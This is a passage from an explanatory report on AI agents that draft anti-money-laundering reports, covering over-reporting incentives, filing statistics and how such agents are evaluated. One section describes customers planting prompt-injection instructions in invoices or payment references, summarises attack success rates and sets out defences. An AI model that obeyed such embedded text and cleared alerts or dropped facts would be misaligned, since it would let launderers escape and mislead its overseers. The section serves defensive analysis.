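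The highest fine that does not push the bank into reporting everything is

F** = c / (β₀ × I₀)

where β₀ is the probability that a transaction with a low signal is laundering, 2.7% here. With a $100 report the limit is $74,000, and with a $10 report it is $7,400. There is also a lower limit, below which the bank would rather risk the fine than monitor at all:

F* = (p₁ × c + m) / (α × δ × I₀)

where p₁ is the probability of a high signal. With a $100 report this comes to $11,500, so any fine between $11,500 and $74,000 works. As reports become cheaper, the upper limit falls faster than the lower one, and below about $7.40 per report the two cross and no fine works.

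Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and could lead banks to report too many harmless transactions. Takáts suggested lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. A fee would replace the cost that technology removed, but it would also discourage reports from small firms that rarely file any.

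However, an agent may also improve the signal. If better evidence gathering raised the signal's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the expected fine for ignoring a low signal would be about $8, and the bank would clear those transactions even if a report cost $10. Better investigation therefore makes crying wolf less likely, but most of the efficiency figures that vendors publish are about speed, which makes it more likely when writing faster is the only improvement.

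Two of the model's assumptions don't fully fit these agents. Takáts assumes that a short report cannot convey how strong the bank's suspicion is. A careful narrative can convey this by stating what the bank doesn't know, as the sound draft on the bakery did. But an agent that describes weak and strong cases in the same confident prose would make the assumption more accurate than it was in 2006. Takáts also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. An agent's query log and case file could let a regulator do so and penalise reports that the bank had no good reason to file.

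### Evidence that banks cry wolf

Takáts found American figures that fit the theory. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These are a few national totals over a short period, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. The paper also mentions a well-known false alarm, a money-laundering report on Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

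Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared reporting before and after inspectors visited banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Some of these banks had presumably been reporting too little, so the pressure brought them closer to the right level.

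dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy from 2009 to 2012, after it began asking banks to use their own judgement in place of fixed criteria. The researchers concluded that false alarms probably increased and misses decreased. But they inferred the decrease in misses from their theoretical model, because nobody can count laundering that nobody found. They also cite earlier work in which over-reporting fell in the Netherlands and rose in the United States after similar reforms.

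### When software reads the reports

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency can read 1,000 reports a year. Drafting agents raise the number it receives each year from 2,000 to 8,000, while the share that are useful falls from 10% to 4%. The number of useful reports filed rises from 200 to 320, but if staff choose what to read at random, the number of useful reports they read falls from 100 to 40.

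No sensible agency reads at random. It could have software flag promising reports, read those first and use any remaining time on the rest:

| How the agency chooses | Useful reports read, of 2,000 filed | Useful reports read, of 8,000 filed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 40 |
| Software flags 60% of useful reports and 20% of the others | 147 | 111 |
| Software flags 80% of useful reports and 10% of the others | 176 | 250 |

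The agency gains from the increase in reports if it uses the better software, but with the weaker software it still loses, though less than before. If software could read every report as well as a person, the limit of 1,000 would disappear and the police would gain the extra 120 useful reports with no offsetting loss.

The customers would still be worse off. The number of useless reports rises from 1,800 to 7,680, and many of those will name innocent people. Software that reads the reports may also increase the harm from each one. A false statement that Cole was convicted does little damage if nobody opens the report, but much more if software finds it and links it to other records.

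FinCEN is building tools of this kind. It had the equivalent of 259 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year, when institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. To read them all, each employee would have had to read about 74 every working day. FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* describes plans for an application called FinChat, planned for spring 2026, that would use the reports and other data to answer staff questions. A second tool, planned for that summer, would let outside users such as police search narratives by meaning instead of by exact words. A search for "cash split into small deposits" could find a narrative that mentions only "structuring". FinCEN also asked for $6 million to expand its use of AI and advanced analytics.

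FinCEN already processes reports in bulk. For an operation announced in December 2025, it analysed more than a million reports of large cash transactions and about 87,000 suspicious activity reports to choose over 100 money transmitters and similar firms near the Mexican border for scrutiny, according to Holland & Knight's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (2026). The operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax authorities and more than 50 "compliance outreach letters" to firms that might not be following the rules. FinCEN credited "high-performance data processing", which may or may not have included language models.

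AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, uses AI-enabled analytics to look for signs of financial crime, according to its *Our AI transparency statement*, last updated in August 2026. As of that update, it had not yet deployed any AI that makes decisions without human intervention. But the government's disclosure policy exempts AUSTRAC's intelligence work, so the statement may leave out the most relevant systems.

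Britain's practice is less clear, because there is no detailed public information on how much AI the National Crime Agency applies to the reports it receives. The agency analyses incoming reports, sends the most sensitive ones to the appropriate investigators and makes most of the rest available to police through a secure channel. By May 2026, more than 1,600 law enforcement officials were using its new digital service for these reports (National Crime Agency, 2026).

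### How many reports there are, and how many the police use

US filings grew from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.105 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% on 2024. The gap is too large to be explained by the three-month difference between the fiscal and calendar years, so the two counts probably cover different things.

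British filings have fallen slightly. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* counts 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* gives about 872,000 for the year before and a record of roughly 901,000 in 2021–22.

The flood of reports is still a prediction. Neither country's figures show a surge that language models might have caused, but the figures end in 2025, before many banks had drafting agents. FIS put its agent on general sale only in October 2026.

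The number of reports is also a poor guide to what they contain. According to *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling* (Pape, 2026), banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports in FinCEN's data on human smuggling but accounted for 61% of the dollars, roughly $3 billion. A report that covers a large sum isn't necessarily useful evidence, either.

Nobody has published the share of suspicious activity reports that police open. In 2020, sources told BuzzFeed News and its partners that most were never read. The closest official measurement is for reports of large cash transactions, which are much more numerous. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks file these automatically, without needing to suspect anything, so police probably use a larger share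 of suspicious activity reports.

FinCEN's figures on use are harder to interpret. Agencies searched its data 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, but 61.4 million of those searches came through their own connected systems, which can probably run many of them automatically. A search can also return a report that nobody reads. In five of its programmes, the FBI counted about 20,100 suspicious activity reports that included people it was investigating. That is 0.4% of the year's filings, but the count covers only part of one agency's work, and 464 agencies can search the data.

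At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, about 10% of the criminal investigations opened in 2025 began with a suspicious activity report. About 71% of the investigations opened that year had at least one such report associated with the main subject. Investigators therefore use the reports more often to add to a case than to start one.

That weakens the crying wolf argument somewhat. A detective who searches for a suspect's name gets the reports on that person, and extra reports on other people don't harm the search. Excessive filing does the most damage when officials review new reports to decide whom to investigate, as teams led or joined by IRS investigators do in all 94 federal judicial districts. It also does damage when a suspect shares a name with someone a bank reported for no good reason.

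About 1,400 users of the data answered FinCEN's survey, and 91% of them found the information valuable for detecting or deterring crime. But FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. People who find the data useless have little reason to keep searching it or to answer surveys about it. According to CU Collaborate's *GAO: Make FinCEN Data Available to Financial Institutions*, when GAO asked for more feedback to the institutions that file, FinCEN replied that it "cannot currently provide comprehensive feedback" on the reports' impact. Without that feedback, a bank can't tell whether its agent's reports are any more useful than the old ones.

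### A warning from Australia and some praise

In December 2025, news emerged that AUSTRAC had met several banks to urge more careful use of AI in writing reports, and had privately reprimanded one major bank. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports* attributes the account of the meetings to industry sources. It also quotes AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, who did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports full of data but with little intelligence value. Miller warned that banks might be filing large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties, a practice known as defensive filing.

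Miller said that banks were leaning towards fewer reports of higher quality, and that AUSTRAC would need to "assess" the use of AI just to raise the volume. AUSTRAC has not published how many machine-written reports it received or compared their quality with that of other reports.

A month earlier, Avalon Ingram, a payments executive at SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, had given a more favourable view. O'Donoghue, in *Regulators say SARs reports written with LLMs are 'more accurate'*, reports Ingram as saying that regulators were "applauding the quality" of reports written with language models, and found them more accurate and better at giving context. But Ingram named no regulator and gave no figures, and a company that sells compliance software co-hosted the webinar where Ingram spoke. This second-hand praise is weaker evidence than an official's own words.

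The two accounts could both be true. A bank that uses an agent to improve the 500 reports it would have filed anyway may well earn praise, while another that uses the same agent to file 5,000 may earn a reprimand. Reports written by people also have some faults that a language model could fix immediately, although it could not strengthen a weak suspicion. AUSTRAC's *Updated suspicious matter reporting reference guide*, for example, asks filers to stop writing their grounds for suspicion entirely in capital letters.

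To measure how an agent affects the value of reports, a regulator could take reports from the same bank before and after it adopted the agent, remove the dates, and have investigators rate how useful each report is without knowing which period it came from. The regulator would also need to compare the total number of useful reports, since a bank could raise its average rating by filing fewer reports.

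### Businesses that report nothing

Some businesses file too few reports. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australia's wealth management businesses, a group that includes financial advisers and fund trustees, filed no reports in 2025. Three businesses filed nearly two thirds of the industry's reports. In the agency's compliance report for 2024, 92% of wealth management businesses claimed to have no high-risk customers.

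Some small advisers may have seen nothing suspicious in a year, and AUSTRAC does not estimate how many reports were missing. But it considers the number of reports alarmingly low for a sector in which criminals use stolen identities and hide assets from the tax authorities. In a separate campaign, AUSTRAC found that many Australian branches of foreign banks also firmly believed they were at low risk of money laundering.

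These businesses are like the bank in Takáts's model that does not monitor because the expected fine is too low to justify it. Lower fines or a fee for each report would make them even less likely to monitor. A regulator therefore needs different measures for different filers, and a national total can hide both over-reporting and under-reporting. AUSTRAC wrote to the wealth managers, and says that reporting rose after it took a similar approach with non-bank lenders.

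A drafting agent alone would have nothing to draft for a business that never looks for suspicious activity, but cheaper monitoring might help. A small adviser who cannot afford a compliance analyst could have an agent compare each client's payments with what the adviser knows about that client and flag the unusual ones. The first reports from such a business would probably include many false alarms, since neither the adviser nor the agent would have any experience of which suspicions turn out to be useful.

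## Customers who try to deceive the model

The more alerts agents handle, the more a launderer can gain by deceiving them. Launderers have many chances to do so because the customer under investigation writes much of what the agent reads. Martin Cole supplied the stated purpose of the bakery's wire, the explanation about catering jobs, and the estimate of normal cash deposits given when the bakery opened its account. He would also supply the oven invoice. Strangers write some of the rest, since the sender of a payment chooses its reference and anyone can publish a web page.

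A dishonest customer could give the bank false evidence, such as a forged invoice, or arrange transactions to look like those of an honest business. Both methods fooled bank staff long before language models existed. A newer method is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction.

### Forged documents and invented companies

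False evidence causes harm when the agent weighs up the case. A convincing fake invoice for two ovens would be a good reason to clear the alert. If the bank filed a report anyway, the narrative might describe the purchase as documented. Checking each claim in the draft against its source would not help, because the invoice does contain what the draft attributes to it.

According to AUSTRAC's *Money laundering update 2026*, published in May, criminals increasingly use AI to fabricate identities, fake documents and launder the proceeds of scams. The agency expects AI to make forgeries more realistic and to help criminals set up shell companies that look like real businesses. Some of the agencies and firms it consulted thought launderers might need fewer professional helpers as a result. AUSTRAC's *Proliferation financing update 2026*, which covers money for weapons of mass destruction, adds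 that AI can generate fictitious entities, networks of front companies and false shipping documents. These claims rest on officials' judgement, and AUSTRAC did not estimate how much laundering involves AI, as Finance Magnates points out in *AUSTRAC Names AI and Virtual Assets as New Laundering Layer*.

Forged documents can deceive lenders on a large scale, as an Australian investigation into home loans shows. In February 2026, news emerged that the Commonwealth Bank had identified about A$1 billion in suspect home loans. AUSTRAC and ten major banks then pooled their data in a project called Operation Claw. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* describes inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs, and invented or unverifiable business activity. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared in many of the applications.

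AUSTRAC referred about 200 brokers, lawyers, accountants and companies to the authorities, according to The Adviser's *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe* (2026). It also received about 1,800 suspicious matter reports after it warned lenders about the suspected mortgage fraud scheme. AUSTRAC says the suspected fraud could total hundreds of millions of dollars, while The Adviser cites reports of at least A$4 billion, though the two figures may count different things. In a separate case that began with loans from National Australia Bank, police had charged 35 people by late November, according to Tchetchenian's *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges* (2026).

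It is unclear how many of the forgeries involved AI. Richardson's *Big banks, AUSTRAC race to uncover $1 billion AI-driven mortgage fraud scams* cites sources who said that fake business owners had used AI to falsify accounts and invoices, which complicit accountants then signed off. But Australia's Treasury (2026) advised a minister in March that the only known signs of AI use were in media commentary. Lenders had told Treasury informally that most of the forgeries they saw were made by "traditional" methods.

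The banks granted these loans, so the documents passed whatever human or automated checks the banks had. Richardson reports that borrowers were also repaying the Commonwealth Bank loans as agreed, so there were no missed payments to reveal the fraud. Software may have an advantage over people because it can compare thousands of applications and find several that share a document layout or an internet address. But a forgery that deceives an agent once will probably deceive it again.

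The best protection is to get the fact from someone other than the customer. Two Australian banking associations want lenders to have access to verified tax office data, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026). An investigator who calls the oven manufacturer should get the telephone number from a source other than the invoice.

Checking with the issuer fails if the issuer is part of the fraud, as some of the accountants allegedly were, or is itself a shell company. The bank then has to look for connections between customers, some of whom will be at other banks. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said that "each bank may see only one fragment."

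### Behaviour shaped to look ordinary

A launderer whose transactions look ordinary may not need false documents, because the monitoring system may never raise an alert for an agent or analyst to investigate. AUSTRAC expects AI to make it easier to imitate legitimate customers' behaviour. Even if an alert did arise, a human analyst would be fooled too, because every ledger entry would be genuine.

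Larger crimes are harder to disguise this way. A small bakery can plausibly account for only so much cash, so a large scheme needs many businesses or a long time. Links between those businesses, such as shared owners or payments to the same recipient, may expose the scheme to the bank. An agent could search for such links far more cheaply than a person could, but only if the bank also gives it the records of customers who have not triggered an alert.

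Making the monitoring system more sensitive is a poor substitute. Deceptive customers can make their transactions look like those of honest customers, so most of the extra alerts would flag innocent people.

### Text that the model treats as an instruction

A language model receives the bank's instructions and the case file as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give priority to the bank's instructions, but a model may still follow an instruction inside a document. An instruction in an invoice could lead the agent to recommend clearing the alert, skip a record or leave a fact out of the draft. Such an instruction could affect any step in which a model reads outside text, including the final validation if the validating model reads the same document.

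*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, lists blockchain transaction memos as one place where such text can appear. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) names customer identification forms and compliance summaries as possible targets.

A human analyst who found such an instruction would not obey it, and would probably consider it the most suspicious thing in the file. But the analyst may never see it, because a document can contain text that only software reads.

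No published test appears to have measured prompt injection against an agent that handles money-laundering alerts. In the closest test, *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models write industrial compliance documents, such as chemical hazard summaries and customs classifications. They put malicious instructions in either the source documents or the prompt. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the instruction was in a source document, which is the only place a bank's customer could normally put it.

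Attempts to make the model abandon its instructions worked least often, in 47.7% of trials. The most successful attacks told the model to replace a true fact with a false one. They worked on OpenAI's older GPT-4o every time and on a Claude Sonnet model 45% of the time, although nearly all the other attacks failed on the Claude model. Watson and colleagues suggest that such a request resembles normal use, since people often ask a model to correct a fact. Bank customers also have good reasons to correct their records, so an agent can't ignore every message that disputes a record.

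The other three models were small open-weight ones, and between 84% and 90% of the attacks on them succeeded. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which was tried in Co-Investigator AI as a model that banks could host themselves. A bank that chooses a small model to keep its case files private may therefore make it easier for customers to manipulate the outcome. Larger open-weight models might resist attacks better, but this test did not include any.

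### Success rates against stronger models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

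Anthropic used a later set of 1,130 attacks from the same organisers in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. These are the chances that at least one attack succeeds:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not stated | 30.4% |
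| GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated | 43.9% |

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, the large differences between versions of GPT-5.6 suggest that a bank should test the exact model it plans to use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in direct messages better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A drafting agent receives case files through tools, so an attack hidden in a case file would be of the second kind.

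Both companies have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports better resistance to prompt injection. But it lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. At a bank, the model might believe a customer who writes that a branch manager has already approved a payment.

Fixed sets of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Anthropic also used attackers that adapt. In one test, attack software made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. Adding a filter that inspects incoming material reduced this to four scenarios. In a test of web browsing with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged in December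 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Attacks succeed much more often when the test includes older models without safeguards. In *INFUSE* (2026), the agent was compromised in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. The attacks also made agents worse at their assigned tasks. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 77.5% to 62.6%. A customer could therefore spoil an investigation without gaining control of the agent.

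These rates may overstate the risk to a bank because participants in the competition saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for this reason. A launderer usually doesn't know what instructions the bank's agent has. Failed attempts also leave evidence in the bank's records. If 1,000 accounts in a network each made one attempt with a 0.2% chance of success, about two would succeed and 998 would fail.

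But most of the tests measure obvious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. A launderer only needs the agent to recommend clearing an alert, which it routinely does for legitimate reasons, so a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions would not stop it.

### Defences and their limits

The bank can first make sure the model treats customers' text as data rather than as instructions. Microsoft isolates untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting and has developed FIDES, a system that controls how information from such text can flow through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

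A bank could go further and have a separate model, with no access to tools, read Cole's message and fill in a short form with the claimed source of the cash (catering), the claimed purpose of the wire (ovens) and any documents attached (none). The agent that recommends a decision would see only the form. If software restricts what each field can contain, an instruction in the message would be unlikely to reach that agent. But the form could still contain a customer's lies, and it might omit an unusual detail that clears an honest customer, so the investigator should still see the original message.

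The system should also record where each fact came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. In the bakery's file, this might look as follows:

| Fact | Origin | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 deposits totaling $131,600 | Bank's ledger | Deposit slips |
| Normal cash deposits of up to $25,000 a month | Cole, when the bakery opened its account | Earlier deposits, tax records |
| Cash came from catering | Cole's message | Catering clients |
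| Wire paid for two ovens | Cole's message | Oven manufacturer |
| Fraud conviction of a Martin Cole | Newspaper | Court record with a date of birth |

The agent should take amounts, dates and recipients from the ledger even when an invoice also gives them. A forged invoice can't change what the bank recorded, and a mismatch between the two is useful evidence. But the ledger can't show why Cole made the payment. Some of the bank's other records, such as the customer profile, look more official than an invoice but only repeat what the customer told the bank. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, but this helps only if the same person did not supply them all.

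Fixed rules can then enforce the most important conditions. For example, ordinary software could prevent the agent from clearing an alert if the only innocent explanation comes from the customer and nobody has confirmed it. The wording of an invoice could not override this rule, because the software checks the recorded origin of the explanation and doesn't read the invoice. The software could also send a case to a person whenever a filter finds text that resembles an instruction.

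A strict rule would send more honest customers to a second investigation, because many can offer only their word and their own paperwork. If Cole's catering clients really did pay in cash and he kept no receipts, the agent could not clear him however much it checked.

### Accusations planted against an innocent customer

Someone other than the customer can also try to deceive the agent. A business rival or former partner could publish a false story about Cole or put an incriminating remark in the reference field of a payment to the bakery. There seems to be no published case of this in money-laundering compliance. But the attacker in Dziemian and colleagues' competition was anyone who controlled a piece of outside text, and such a person could just as easily want to harm a customer as help one.

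A human analyst could also believe a planted accusation, and the incentive to file defensively makes this problem worse. A system built mainly to stop launderers may question every favourable statement about a customer but accept unfavourable ones from strangers. Even a failed prompt injection could mislead the bank into blaming Cole for an instruction that someone else put in a payment reference.

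The rules on origin and confirmation therefore need to apply to accusations as well as excuses. A bank can't simply discard an unconfirmed accusation, since some are true and the legal standard is only suspicion. If it mentions one in a report, the narrative should state who made the accusation, as far as the bank knows, and that the bank could not confirm it.

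## Measuring accuracy when the truth is rarely known

If the bank clears the bakery's alert and nothing more happens, the bank's records would look the same whether Martin Cole bought two ovens with money from catering or laundered $131,600. The bank would probably count the case as a success for its agent either way.

If the bank files a report instead, it will seldom hear what the police did with it. Even proof that Cole was innocent would not make the report a mistake, because a report records only a suspicion. The bank also might not look at him again. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies confirmed that banks don't have to do a separate review after a report to check whether the suspicious activity has continued.

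### Outcomes that exist only for some customers

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its main example is bail in the United States, where judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Researchers can find out whether a released defendant later failed to appear in court, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. The judges' decisions therefore determine which outcomes (labels) exist. Researchers can't safely infer the missing outcomes from released defendants who look similar on paper, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

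At a bank, an escalated alert gets a second investigation that may establish what happened, while a cleared alert usually gets nothing. A bank that scores an agent by its agreement with past analysts fills this gap by treating every cleared customer as innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 old alerts include 50 true cases. Analysts escalated 40 of those and cleared the other 10, and they also escalated 100 innocent customers:

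| Agent | Agreement with analysts | True cases missed | Innocent customers escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision | 100% | 10 | 100 |
| Also escalates the 10 missed cases | 99% | 0 | 100 |
| Escalates those 10 and clears 50 of the innocent customers | 94% | 0 | 50 |

The best agent gets the lowest score.

Old decisions can also reflect a practice that regulators have since discouraged. FinCEN said in the same October 2025 answers that deposits at or near $10,000 are not enough alone to require a report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer was trying to avoid the cash report. If a bank's analysts used to report every customer with such deposits, an agent graded against their decisions would score well by doing the same. The bakery is a stronger case for a report because its deposits were also about six times their normal level.

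Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. They start with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the most known outcomes. An algorithm then chooses which of the defendants released by that judge to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the results.

A bank could adapt this if it assigns alerts to analysts at random. Say a cautious analyst escalates 200 of 1,000 alerts, and second-level investigators confirm 30 as true cases. A more relaxed analyst escalates 100 of another 1,000, and investigators confirm 22. The agent picks 100 of the cautious analyst's 200 escalations to keep. If those include 26 of the 30 true cases, the agent has probably done better than the relaxed analyst with the same number of escalations. But the comparison doesn't cover the 800 alerts that the cautious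 analyst cleared.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

A claim that an agent is 95% accurate could refer to any of four measurements:

| Measurement | Question in the bakery case | Source of the right answer | What a perfect score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with analysts | Would the bank's analysts have escalated the alert? | Past decisions | The analysts' own mistakes |
| Agreement with written policy | Does the decision follow the bank's rules? | The policy, applied to the facts | A bad policy |
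| Truth of statements | Did the bakery make 14 deposits averaging $9,400? | The ledger | A missing explanation, or facts that justify no suspicion |
| Usefulness to investigators | Does the report help the police? | Investigators' ratings, or what they did with it | Harm to innocent people named in it |

The TikTok Pay test measured agreement with expert analysts, because it treated their decisions as correct. Huyut's sanctions test measured agreement with a written policy, and the checks on financial answers measured mainly whether statements matched their sources. None of them measured usefulness to the police.

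The measurements can also conflict. A report on Cole that gives only the deposits and the wire could follow the policy and contain no false statement, yet waste a detective's time by leaving out the ovens. A bank therefore has to choose a measure that fits the decision it is making. For example, a high score for truthful narratives is almost irrelevant to deciding whether an agent should clear alerts alone.

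### What published studies leave out

Keyur Gabani's *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* examines the evidence for using language models in live fraud work. Gabani started from the reference lists of three earlier surveys and followed citations through April and May 2026. The final set has 49 sources: 18 on fraud, scams and investigation, 14 on moderating online content, and 17 on general problems such as prompt injection. Gabani excluded about a dozen papers because they used "LLM" for an older kind of language model that doesn't write text.

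Gabani recorded each source's role for the model and the kinds of evidence it offered, with strict definitions. A study counted as reporting cost only if it gave an amount of money or enough information to estimate one, so a count of tokens did not qualify. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right, counted only if the study tested it or something close to it, such as the reliability of a decision threshold. These are the counts for the 18 fraud and investigation sources:

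| Evidence reported | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | 0 |
| Cost in money | 0 |
| Calibration | 0 |
| Running time for a whole batch | 1 |
| Tokens used | 1 |
| Performance as fraud patterns change | 1 |
| Evidence from reviewers or users | 3 |

Gabani describes adversarial tests as usually absent from these sources, but gives no count.

The lack of calibration evidence matters most when an agent clears alerts. An agent might assign a 0.3% probability of wrongdoing to each alert in a group where 2% are true cases. With the 0.5% threshold from the earlier example, it would clear alerts that the bank should escalate, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

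One of the most thorough studies in the set tested an agent called FAA on 500 credit card fraud investigations. It measured whether each step produced relevant evidence and whether the reasoning was consistent, but it did not report time, cost, calibration or resistance to attack.

The zeros are a reason for caution, but they do not show that nobody has measured these things. Gabani worked alone, so no second person checked the coding. Gabani also searched specifically for evidence from live moderation systems, but not for cost and speed figures in fraud work. Banks and payment firms also avoid publishing details that criminals could exploit. Newer studies have begun to report some of these figures. Huyut, for example, reports a median of 1.4 to 9.4 seconds per model call in the sanctions test. Huyut had planned to measure cost too, but the server returned the same value on all 25,165 calls.

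### How many cleared alerts to check

A bank can learn how often its agent misses a true case by having people investigate a random sample of cleared alerts from scratch. Suppose they check n alerts and find no miss. If the true miss rate among cleared alerts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

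The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. At 40 alerts a day, one person would need this long:

| Alerts checked, with no miss found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses still possible in 100,000 cleared alerts | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 75 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 750 |

Even a miss rate of 0.1% can mean that the agent cleared a substantial share of the true cases, because the rate is a share of all cleared alerts, nearly all of which involve innocent customers. If the original alerts included 1,000 true cases, 100 misses would mean that the agent had cleared one true case in ten. A single miss in the sample of 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

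The formula also assumes that the checkers recognise every miss they review. If they catch only a share c, the bound becomes 3/(n × c). At the illustrative 30% catch rate used earlier, checking 3,000 alerts would give a bound of about 330 misses per 100,000. Checkers who read the agent's summary instead of the original records will probably catch fewer misses.

A bank may check a larger share of the risky alerts to find more misses, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cleared alerts depended on a doubtful judgement about a name. The bank checks 1,500 of those and finds 15 misses, then checks 1,500 of the other 95,000 and finds none. Treating the 3,000 as one random sample would give an estimate of 500 misses. The correct estimate is 50, because the 1% miss rate applies only to the 5,000 risky alerts. The other 95,000 could still contain up to about 190 more.

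### A safety result that a data error reversed

Mistakes in the test itself can matter as much as the size of the sample. Before running the models on the study data, Huyut had written down and sealed the hypotheses of the sanctions test. A model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was less than two percentage points above that of the policy rule, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. All three models passed. Then Huyut found an error in the data, and without the affected customers all three failed:

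| Model | Miss rate minus the rule's, in percentage points (95% interval) | Without the affected customers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.1 (−1.1 to +1.3) | +1.9 (+1.2 to +2.9) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | +0.4 (−0.7 to +1.7) | +2.2 (+1.4 to +3.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.3 (−1.4 to +0.8) | +1.6 (+0.9 to +2.5) |

The error was in the program that created the customers. For some of the people on the sanctions lists, it was supposed to change one digit of the day of birth, which the bank's policy treats as a harmless discrepancy. If this gave day 0 or a day above 28, the program used 18 instead. For someone born on the 30th, both digits were then different, which the policy treats as a conflict. The rule followed the policy and cleared the 21 affected customers, but the answer key listed them as people to escalate, so the rule appeared to miss them. The models escalated them against the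 policy and were marked correct.

Huyut discovered this because the rule's miss rate was 1.8% when it should have been zero. The rule applied the date policy exactly, and no listed person was meant to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced every miss to the same fault. In the pilot, two such customers had also raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut had not investigated. Huyut used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to write the experiment's code and to trace the error.

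With the corrected figures, the test does not establish that the models are safe by the chosen standard. It does not prove them unsafe either, since two of the three estimates are still below two points. Huyut made the correction after seeing the results and did not create replacements for the 21 excluded customers, but the case for excluding them is strong because their records contradict the answer key.

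A bank can copy this safeguard by also testing software whose scores it knows in advance. A program that escalates every alert must miss none of the true cases, and one that clears every alert must miss all of them. If either gets a different score, the test is faulty.

### Tests a bank can run

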